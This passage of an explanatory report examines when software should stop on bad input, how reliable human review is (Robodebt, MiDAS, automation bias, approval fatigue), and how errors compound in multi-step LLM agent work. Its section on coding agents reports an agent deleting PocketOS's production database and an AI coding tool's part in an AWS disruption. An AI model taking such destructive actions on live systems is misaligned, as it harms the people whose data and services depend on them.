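The engineers stopped the faulty lists at 14:24 and sent out an old one. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare gave no estimate of the cost but called the outage its worst since 2019. It planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from outside users, add more switches for turning off features across the network, and review how each part of the program handles errors. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on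 5 December.

### Coding agents that act on live systems

None of these inputs came from a language model. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data for the company's service. The explanation of how this happened comes only from the company's founder, so it deserves less weight than an investigator's report.

Whatever the details of the deletion, a database normally carries out any valid command from an account with permission to give it, unless the operator has set a limit on deletions or requires a person's approval. The database cannot check whether a deletion command is a mistake, because that depends on what the sender was supposed to do.

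A disruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon attributed the disruption to user error. It had a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells Kiro, but the explanation may still be correct. If someone gives an agent more access than its task requires and the agent then makes a bad decision, both the person and the agent contribute to the damage. The term "user error" covers only the person's contribution and leaves open whether the agent's decision was sound.

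### Stopping compared with carrying on

The table compares the six cases. The last column is a judgement about a person who sees the same data as the program and knows what the data are for.

| Case | Input | What the program did | Missing safeguard | Reported cost | Would a reader have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Thruster figures in the wrong unit | Carried on | End-to-end test against the specification | $125 million spacecraft | Navigators did, but nobody resolved it |
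| UK air traffic control, 2023 | Valid flight plan with a code shared by two places | Stopped by design | Handling of duplicate codes; quarantine for one plan | £75–100 million; over 700,000 passengers affected | Very likely |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Pattern that used a 21st field when the program supplied 20 | Crashed | Comparison of the two numbers | $500 million by Delta's own estimate | Not from the file alone |
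| Google Cloud, 2025 | Policy with blank fields | Crashed repeatedly | Handling of missing values | Three-hour outage | Probably |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | List with duplicate rows | New version stopped; old version gave scores of zero | Check on the list before release | Nearly six hours to full recovery | Probably |
| PocketOS, 2026 (founder's account) | Deletion command from a coding agent | Carried it out | Limit on what the agent could delete | Deletion of the production database | Probably, if asked to approve it |

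In the Mars and PocketOS cases, and in Cloudflare's older program, software carried on with a bad input. The air traffic software was designed to stop to keep bad data from controllers, and the stop caused the disruption. CrowdStrike's and Google's programs also stopped, but nobody had designed them to stop in that situation. Cloudflare's newer program falls in between, because its designers had set a limit on the number of features, but the code's only response to a list over the limit was to halt.

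A stop is "safe" only with respect to a particular danger. For NATS, the danger was that a controller would act on false flight data, and the stop prevented that. It did not help passengers, whose main risk that day was cancellation. CrowdStrike's crash had no comparable benefit, since it disabled the computers that the pattern being enforced was supposed to protect.

These failures also complicate the view in the tianpan.co post on crashes that crashing keeps a pipeline reliable. A crash did make each problem visible, and Google's engineers found the cause in only 10 minutes. The orbiter's navigation software never crashed, and its error lasted until the spacecraft was lost. But visibility helps only if the stop affects a small enough part of the system for somebody to repair it in time. If the flight planning system had set aside the single flight plan for a clerk, the problem would have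 been just as visible without a national shutdown.

### Whether a person reading the data would have noticed

The flight plan is the strongest case for having a human reader. Anyone following the route on a map would have seen that the DVL before the Atlantic crossing could not be the exit from UK airspace. The software also had the order of the waypoints and detected that the result was impossible, but it could not determine which DVL was meant.

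NATS calculated that replacing 80% of the software's capacity by hand during the busiest seven months of the year would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented the entire loss from a £75 million to £100 million failure about once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much manual entry to introduce more errors. The Civil Aviation Authority panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified.

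Someone who opened Google's policy would probably have noticed the blank fields, and someone who opened Cloudflare's list would probably have noticed the repeated feature names. But Cloudflare produced 288 lists a day, and Google's policy was in use around the world within seconds, so a reader could have stopped these files only if the companies had held each one for review. The missing check could have been automated, since a program could have looked for blanks and duplicates without a noticeable delay.

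A reader would have helped CrowdStrike least, because the new pattern was correct according to the definition and did not show that the program supplied only 20 values. Finding the mismatch required comparing the definition with the program's code. CrowdStrike now makes this comparison automatically whenever it builds the program, and the check also confirmed that no other pattern type had the same problem.

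The orbiter is the only case in which people are known to have examined the bad data long before the damage. The navigators could have learned little from a single figure in the file, since a thruster push in pound-seconds looks much like one in newton-seconds. They noticed the error by comparing the figures with the spacecraft's observed motion, and they had more than five months to act. NASA (2009) later attributed the missed opportunity to an incomplete understanding of the spacecraft's design and poor communication between the teams. The navigators' detection rate for the error was zero because, although they noticed it, they neither stopped nor repaired it.

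## What a human reader catches and misses

The argument against giving unread outputs to programs assumes that a human reader stops or repairs many of the wrong ones. How many depends on the reader, the kind of error, and the reader's time and authority to act. Two government programmes that cut back human checking offer some evidence, and research on how people use automation suggests that readers may catch fewer errors than the argument assumes.

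### What a reader contributes

A reader can often use context to correct an obvious slip. A clerk who sees an invoice dated 31 June knows that June has 30 days and looks for the right date. A reader can also notice that a value is implausible, such as an €84,000 bill for a small office's printer paper, without knowing the right one. The clerk can't correct that amount but can refuse to pay until the supplier confirms it. Noticing a problem does little good if the work goes ahead anyway, as it did before the Mars orbiter was lost.

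People also work slowly, which doesn't help them recognise errors but does limit how many take effect before a supplier complains. A clerk who spends two minutes on each invoice can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. If a fault makes every amount wrong and the clerk misses it, the company makes at most 240 wrong payments before the next morning. A program could post the whole month's 10,000 invoices in minutes.

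### The rate of errors that pass

The invoice model's error rate (p) is 1%. The rate of errors that get past the clerk is p(1 − d), which falls as the clerk's detection rate (d) rises. The table gives the results per 10,000 invoices.

| Detection rate | Wrong payments |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 10% | 90 |

If the share of errors a reader catches drops from 90% to 80%, the number of wrong payments doubles, while a drop from 20% to 10% adds only an eighth. A lapse of attention therefore matters most when the reader has been catching most errors and the company has come to rely on that.

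Higher volume lowers d even if the reader is as careful as before. Suppose the clerk has time to read 10,000 invoices a month and the company starts receiving 30,000. If the clerk reads a third of them and still catches 90% of the errors in those, the overall detection rate is 30%. The company then pays 210 of 300 wrong amounts, up from 10, so tripling the volume has multiplied the wrong payments by 21. If the clerk instead hurries through all 30,000, and tiredness and haste cut the detection rate to 50%, the company makes 150 wrong payments.

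Plausible errors lower d in a less visible way. Suppose that 80 of the model's 100 monthly errors are obvious and the clerk catches 95% of them, while the other 20 look reasonable and the clerk catches 20%. Four obvious errors and 16 plausible ones get through, which makes a detection rate of 80%. The company then buys a better model that makes only 10 obvious errors but the same 20 plausible ones. The error rate has fallen by 70%, yet about 16 or 17 wrong payments still go out each month instead of 20. The clerk's detection rate has dropped to 45% although the clerk works exactly as before. (Automated reviewers miss plausible wrong figures too.)

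### Robodebt

Australia's Centrelink pays welfare benefits that depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Since 2004, the department that runs it had compared the earnings people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Glenn (2017) investigated the programme as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who handles complaints about government agencies. He reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers had time to investigate about 20,000, so they chose those with the highest risk. They could use legal powers to get information from employers.

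The department replaced this process with the scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2016, it used an online system to notify people of discrepancies and ask them to confirm or correct their income. It stopped using its powers to question employers and left people to find their own evidence, sometimes from several years earlier. If someone did not respond or gave incomplete information, the system spread the tax office's income figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated the debt from that average. The department planned about 783,000 of these interventions for 2016–17.

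In an invented example, a student works for a café that reports one job lasting the whole year. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other 13 fortnights she has no shifts, claims a benefit and truthfully declares no earnings. The tax office's total of A$26,000 is correct, but averaging spreads it into A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. According to an article in The Conversation, whose author wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

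The data matching had not changed, but the use of its results had. A discrepancy had previously been a reason for an officer to make enquiries, and now it could become a debt without any. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) says that the debt calculation was also the same as before, although the information going into it was "qualitatively different".

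Having people do the work was not enough to prevent this. In the year before the online system began, staff processed 100,000 discrepancies by hand, using the approach that the department was designing the software to follow. An officer who follows the program's procedure will presumably reach the program's result. Working slowly still helped, though, because it limited the number of cases. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, officers would have needed 39 years to process the number the department planned for a single year.

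In his report, Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision, though he warned that incomplete information could affect the amount. About 20% of the people contacted owed nothing, much as under the manual process, and he objected to calling this an error rate. He was right, since a letter asking about income is not yet a debt. But the figure is also a poor measure of how many of the debts were wrong, because a person who never answered could receive a debt based on an average.

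The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it "neither produced accurate results" nor complied with the law. A debt can be calculated correctly from the data in the system and still differ from what the person owes.

According to Mortgage Business, the government demanded A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. None of these figures shows what share of errors the officers caught. Even a count of the officers' mistakes would be hard to compare with the system's, because the officers had worked on the riskiest cases and the system took on nearly all cases.

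### MiDAS

Unlike Robodebt, the case of Michigan's unemployment agency includes a count of wrong decisions with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. A federal court described MiDAS in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), which allowed a lawsuit over the system to continue.

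1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire.
3. If no answer came within 10 days (14 for people who used paper mail), the result was a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the person denied any intent.
4. It sent a demand for the money and a penalty of two to four times the amount, then collected through tax refunds and wages.

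MiDAS could not determine intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results of a review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

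| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Earlier reviews, which covered only some of the cases, found even higher error rates for the computer. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had upheld only 582 of 7,328 cases that the agency had pulled back from appeal. The much-quoted 93% error rate in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) also came from a partial review.

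Any detection rate calculated from the full review depends on assumptions that may not hold. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases MiDAS flagged were wrong, whether or not an investigator saw them, and that investigators kept all 15 sound ones. If 44% of the investigators' findings were wrong, they let about 12 wrong cases through and stopped the other 73. Their detection rate would then be 86%, close to the careful clerk's.

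But the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. If it tended to send investigators the cases with better evidence, perhaps only 44% of those were wrong before an investigator opened the file, and the investigators may have stopped none of the wrong ones. We can't tell whether this happened without knowing how many flagged cases the investigators dismissed, and the review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud.

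A reversed decision may still have been reasonable, and the person may still have owed money. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In an interim count of 14,454 cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 15% of the reversals to new information from the claimant. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, and the count leaves out 4,955 cases that people had already settled by appeal.

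The two groups were also not clearly separate. The agency says the second group involved "agency staff and contact with the claimant", but the court found that staff could decide cases with the same logic trees (fixed sequences of rules) as the program. In the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness said an examiner had made the decisions, but the record showed the system's label for automatic changes next to each stage. The stages had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

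The interim count also shows what the staff missed. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to be working while claiming. These reversals made up about a third of all the cases in the count, and staff had handled every case. Robodebt involved the same error. Staff had little reason to catch it because averaging was the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. Even a careful reader will approve a program's mistakes if he or she shares the mistaken assumption behind them.

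Before MiDAS, the staff had been reluctant to find people guilty of fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, saw this as a fault and recommended reversing the "culture". They proposed partial automation, in which the system would suggest a decision and an examiner would review it. An examiner who disagreed would have to send the case to a manager for approval, while one who agreed would have no extra step to take. This arrangement keeps a human reader but makes it harder for them to refuse a suggestion, which is a large part of their job.

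### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People also defer to machines when nobody requires them to. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of research, much of it on pilots and other operators, and describes two kinds of mistake that people make with an imperfect decision aid. They overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out (an omission error), or they follow its wrong advice (a commission error). Both experts and novices make these mistakes, and training and instructions do not prevent them. The related habit of monitoring a machine too little appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in most offices.

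More recent work has found the same with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All of them could consult a language model's recommendations while diagnosing written cases, but the researchers had put errors into half of the recommendations one group saw. That group's diagnostic scores were more than ten percentage points lower, even though the physicians were free to ignore the advice and had training that should have helped them judge it. The trial was small, and a doctor with a real patient has more information than a written case provides.

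These findings are a serious objection to the premise about human readers. If the output being checked also shapes the reader's judgement, d is lower than it would be for someone who worked out the answer before comparing. But d is still above zero. Many participants in such experiments reject bad advice, and even on the least favourable reading, the Michigan figures concern people who were applying the agency's own rules.

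A coding agent may ask the user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, sometimes dozens of times in an afternoon. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't show how many harmful requests users catch. Users refuse 70 out of 1,000 requests. If 50 of the 1,000 were harmful, the refusals might include all of them or none, so the detection rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. A careful user of a good agent would approve most requests, but so would a careless user of any agent. The high approval rate does explain how users form the habit of approving requests without reading them closely, since a user who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred has little reason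 to check the next one carefully.

### The outages of November 2026

Within about a week in mid-November 2026, failures disrupted several US banks, air travel, Microsoft's Outlook email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. At the time, AI models were finding security flaws in software faster than companies could repair them. Microsoft alone had addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a security firm cited in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026).

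In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches for such flaws. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told her that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If he is right, an approver could confirm that the flaw was real and that the patch repaired it, without being able to tell that the patch would break something else. Paying closer attention would not have caught the error, because it was not in anything the approver could see.

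The number of updates may have mattered as much. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. But he would not call the outages a failure of implementation. He compared them to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The value of working slowly is therefore limited, because an engineer who holds back a patch leaves a known flaw open to attack, which can be worse than the late payment a clerk risks by holding back an invoice.

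Companies could reduce the load by being selective, as the Australian officers were. A researcher quoted in Khaleej Times said attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026. Patching those first would leave more time to test each change, though attackers may exploit one of the other flaws next.

The cause of the outages is in dispute. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) collects the operators' explanations. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug unrelated to cybersecurity, Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade and said AI had nothing to do with it, and the aviation authority blamed a flood of data from routers in Texas and Arkansas. Only the NSA's outage had an explicit public link to AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency had been patching a flaw that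 researchers found with heavy AI assistance.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, think the disruptions had separate causes, and they attribute the flight disruptions to the replacement of old copper wiring. They also cite a newspaper report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers that rushed patches contributed to some of the outages. JPMorgan's statement does not rule this out, since installing a patch can introduce or expose a bug.

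As of 19 November, Clayton saw no sign that the outages were related. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, called JPMorgan's outage "an isolated incident", though an unnamed source said the office planned to check what the bank had told it. The public accounts do not describe who approved the patches or what those people saw, so Shah's explanation of how approval can fail is plausible but unconfirmed in the banks' case.

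### When human review deserves trust

To check an output, a reader needs evidence from outside it. The Australian officers could ask an employer when a person had worked, and the clerk can look at the scanned invoice. Someone who sees only the extracted amount or the recommended patch can judge little more than whether it looks reasonable. For a patch, the outside evidence might be a list of the systems that depend on the changed software, or the result of a trial on a copy of those systems.

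The reader also has to be free to disagree with both the output and the rule behind it. Michigan's staff could not have corrected the averaging of wages case by case while the agency required it. If rejecting an output requires a manager's signature and approving it doesn't, the number of rejections will depend on the paperwork as well as the errors.

A shortage of readers causes a noticeable queue if outputs have no effect until someone reads them, but it lowers d without anyone noticing if unread outputs take effect anyway. Under Australia's manual process, the roughly 280,000 discrepancies a year that officers did not reach led to no debt. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, a person's failure to respond could be enough for a debt or a finding of fraud.

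The people affected by an automated decision can check it after it is made, and they often know facts that the program lacks. The Royal Commission recommended giving them a clear path to a review and a plain explanation of how the system works, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In Michigan, people often learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

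An organisation can measure d by planting known errors among the real outputs and recording the share the reader catches. Small tests give only a rough estimate. If a clerk catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so between 1% and 32% of errors may be getting through. With 180 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%. The planted errors have to be as plausible as the model's own, or the test will measure how well the clerk spots obvious slips. They also have to arrive unannounced in the ordinary flow of work, because a clerk who knows a test is under way will read more carefully than usual.

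## How errors accumulate over many steps

An error that no reader or check catches is carried into the next step. An agent that closes a company's monthly accounts, for example, may look up hundreds of amounts, enter them and add them together. Even if it nearly always gets a step right, its chance of finishing the job without an error shrinks with each step. Simple arithmetic shows how fast, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold in real systems, so the calculated chance can be too low or too high.

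### The formula and its assumptions

Let a be the accuracy per step, which is 1 − p. The chance of getting two steps right is a × a, and for n steps it is aⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, a job of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a job of 100 steps 37%, and a job of 500 steps less than 1%.

The same equation gives the horizon, the length of job that a system completes at a chosen success rate s. Setting aⁿ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

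n = ln s / ln a.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is small, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/p, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw the hopeful conclusion that small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the horizon. For example, a model that improves from 99% to 99.5% on a test of short tasks seems to have made little progress, but its horizon has grown from 69 steps to 138.

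The last column matters most to a company whose software acts on results that nobody reads. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step can complete 693 steps without an error half the time, but only 10 steps if the company accepts at most one bad job in a hundred.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that errors are never corrected. Sinha and colleagues derive it under these assumptions and then test how language models depart from them.

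### Accuracy that varies

When jobs differ in difficulty, a formula based on average accuracy underestimates the success rate, and the gap widens as jobs get longer. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on the easy half of a company's jobs and is 98% accurate per step on the hard half. Its average accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts that 50% of 69-step jobs will succeed. The actual rate is 62%, because all of the easy jobs succeed and so do 25% of the hard ones. At 693 steps, the formula predicts one success in a thousand, but the easy half still succeeds.

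This variation can be very large. Microsoft gave several models 507 tasks from fields such as retail, travel and consulting, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of all attempts. If every attempt had had a 67% chance of passing, the model would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, and so probably on none of the 507. It passed all 20 on 241 of them. GPT-5.4 passed almost as many attempts, 65%, but passed all 20 on only 128 tasks. These results show how an average can combine tasks that a model reliably gets right with tasks that it often gets wrong, although they come from repeated attempts at the same task rather than successive steps in a job.

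Accuracy can also fall during a job, which makes the formula too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task simple enough for small models. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and report the result. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the right answer is −7. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means the model carried out a known procedure incorrectly.

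All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it in 15 turns implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

The first turn was a poor guide to later ones partly because it was the easiest. The total started at zero, so the model only had to look up a number and repeat it. When the researchers tested looking up and adding separately, the models were almost perfect at both. The errors came when the models had to do both while keeping track of the total. A model's accuracy on an isolated operation may therefore overstate its accuracy on the same operation within a longer task.

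### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline might have happened because the growing record of the conversation made the task harder, or because the models' mistakes in that record led to further mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record contained no errors, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. They call this further drop self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from the models' training in text prediction, since another wrong total is a likely continuation of a long series of wrong totals.

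Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also became less accurate as the share of errors in the record rose. When the record contained no errors, they were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone was largely no longer a problem for models of this size.

Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independence, but it does not shorten the horizon as the formula defines it. The horizon counts steps up to the first error, and until then the record contains no errors to copy. After the first error, a run is likely to go wrong again. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs free of errors. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 steps, divided into 10 jobs of 100 steps each. Errors that fall at random spoil about six jobs, whereas if they all fall in one job, the other nine have no errors. The spoiled job is then much worse,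 and a process that relies on the agent to notice and repair its own errors will work least well when errors are most frequent.

Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering avoided the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because developers train such models by rewarding correct results, which weakens the tendency to continue a pattern. The models may also have worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

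Accuracy still fell when ordinary models wrote out their steps, as the researchers found by giving Gemma 3 models a record with worked steps and inserted errors. Telling models to recheck their totals at every turn had mixed results, because the checks used up the space available for the conversation and sometimes contained arithmetic errors of their own. Deleting all but the most recent turns from the record helped considerably. This works for a running total, since the latest total contains everything the next step needs, but it would not work for an agent that has to remember an instruction from an hour earlier. Taking a majority vote over several of the model's answers improved accuracy only slightly.

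Reasoning also let models do more in one go. In another test, the researchers gave models a list of words all at once and found the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. Stronger models have since replaced these, which date from 2025.

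Keeping a running total is far simpler than most work that people delegate. To look for self-conditioning in realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent looking for a product in an online shop kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that people can often disagree about which steps in such a run were wrong, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the controlled test.

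### Documents that models edit repeatedly

Errors can also accumulate in the document being edited. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. Checking thousands of edited documents against correct versions would have required an expert in each field to write those versions, so they first needed another way to check the edits.

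To solve this, the researchers had the model undo its own work. In one example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of spending. In a new session, with no record of the first, it receives those files and merges them back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. The researchers call this pair of edits a round trip. They chained ten round trips, for a total of 20 interactions, and each interaction after the first started from the previous one's output.

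After every round trip, a program written for that field compared the meaning of the result with that of the original, ignoring differences in wording, and gave it a score from 0 to 100. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg does not affect the score.

All 19 models lost content. The average score after 20 interactions was about 50, and the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 75. The researchers considered a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scored at least 98 at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field where most models met it, with 17 of the 19 doing so. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that models do best where a program can check the answer, because developers can then reward correct answers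 in training.

The measured decay can be compared with simple compounding, in which each round trip preserves the same share of the document as the first. The score after ten round trips would then be the first score, written as a fraction, raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Prediction after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
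| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | less than 1 | 14.7 |

All 19 models finished above their predicted scores. In a longer test of 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7, whereas compounding would have left it at about 5. The scores were still falling, but more and more slowly.

Compounding the results from one round trip also failed to predict which models would do well after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip and nearly 16 points apart after ten. A company that chose between them using a short test could not have foreseen the gap.

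The comparison is loose because a similarity score is not a probability of success. A score of 97 could mean that every document is slightly damaged, or that most are perfect and a few are ruined. The formula aⁿ would apply to the share of documents with no errors, which can't be determined from an average score. The score can also fall more slowly than errors accumulate, because garbling a paragraph a second time may not lower the score any further.

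Laban and colleagues also report the share of runs with at least one critical failure (a drop of 10 points or more in a single round trip), which is closer to a probability. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this share was 6.5% after the first round trip. If every round trip carried that same risk independently, the share would have been 33% after six and 49% after ten. The measured shares were 32% and 38%, so the calculation was nearly right for the first six round trips and then overestimated the risk. For GPT-5.4, which started at 13.9%, the same calculation gives 78% after ten, but the measured share was 55%.

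The decline probably slowed partly because the edits began to repeat. Most of the documents had fewer than ten different pairs of edits, so the researchers reused some pairs. In a separate test that repeated a single pair, GPT-5.4 still scored about 87 after ten round trips, compared with 67 on the same documents with varied edits. Real work, with new instructions every day, would presumably be more like the varied edits. Differences between documents will also slow the average decline, as the mixture of easy and hard jobs did, because documents that a model handles well keep their high scores.

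The critical failures account for at least 80% of each model's total loss. Although the averages decline smoothly, in some runs a document stays almost intact for several rounds and then loses 10 to 30 points or more at once. A few good early results are therefore little reason to stop checking. Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, which a person might notice because the document gets shorter. The strongest models mostly left the content in place but made it wrong, so their errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

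Errors also accumulated faster in longer documents. In a test with GPT-5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens of document (a token is a word or part of one) lowered the score by 0.7 points after two interactions and by 3.6 points after 20. Including irrelevant files alongside the document also lowered the score, slightly at first and more in later interactions.

Four GPT models did worse at editing documents, by an average of six points, when researchers gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models could have used the tools to change a single line instead of writing out the whole document again, but they usually rewrote files by hand. They also had to read two to five times as much text. The two models that used code most, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, lost about three points each, while the other two lost more than eight.

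Laban and colleagues describe their set of tools as basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that readers should not treat it as representative of commercial systems, which can include checks and software built for a particular field. The company calls the test a stress test and says it did not measure whether users' tasks succeeded. Those are fair points, since few people ask for an edit and then its exact reverse ten times in a row. But Microsoft, which sells such systems, gives no figures for how much their checks help.

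The scores will also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o had a final score of 14.7, while GPT-5.4, which is 16 months newer, had 71.5. The newest models in the test are from early 2026, and later ones may well lose less.

### Copying an expert

One reason why errors can build up faster than the number of steps comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. A driving program, for instance, might learn from recordings of how a good driver steers. These contain only the situations that a good driver gets into, so if the program drifts towards the verge, it has no example of how to steer back.

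Suppose the program makes a mistake in a share ε of the situations that appear in the recordings. If it could get back on course at once, a drive of T steps would contain about εT mistakes. If a single mistake instead leaves it off course for the rest of the drive, a mistake at the first step makes all T steps wrong, a mistake at the second makes T − 1 steps wrong, and so on. Adding these up and multiplying by ε gives about εT²/2 wrong steps. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is 5 wrong steps instead of 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the number of wrong steps to about 20.

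Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected total error can grow with the square of the task's length. This is a worst-case limit, and a program that often recovers from its mistakes will do much better.

DAgger, a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a year later, addresses the cause. The program drives, and the expert says what he or she would have done in each situation it reaches, including those near the verge. The developers add these answers to the recordings, train the program again and repeat. The program then learns from its own typical mistakes, and if it can recover easily from each of them, the total error grows in proportion to T instead of T². The method requires an expert to be available throughout training, and no amount of training helps if a mistake can't be undone, such as driving into a ditch.

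Language models have a related problem. During much of their training, they see text that people wrote, but in use they continue their own. Sinha and colleagues note that earlier researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy, because it rewards a model for good results from its own output, so the model can learn to correct its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to reason with such rewards did not self-condition, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the training was the cause.

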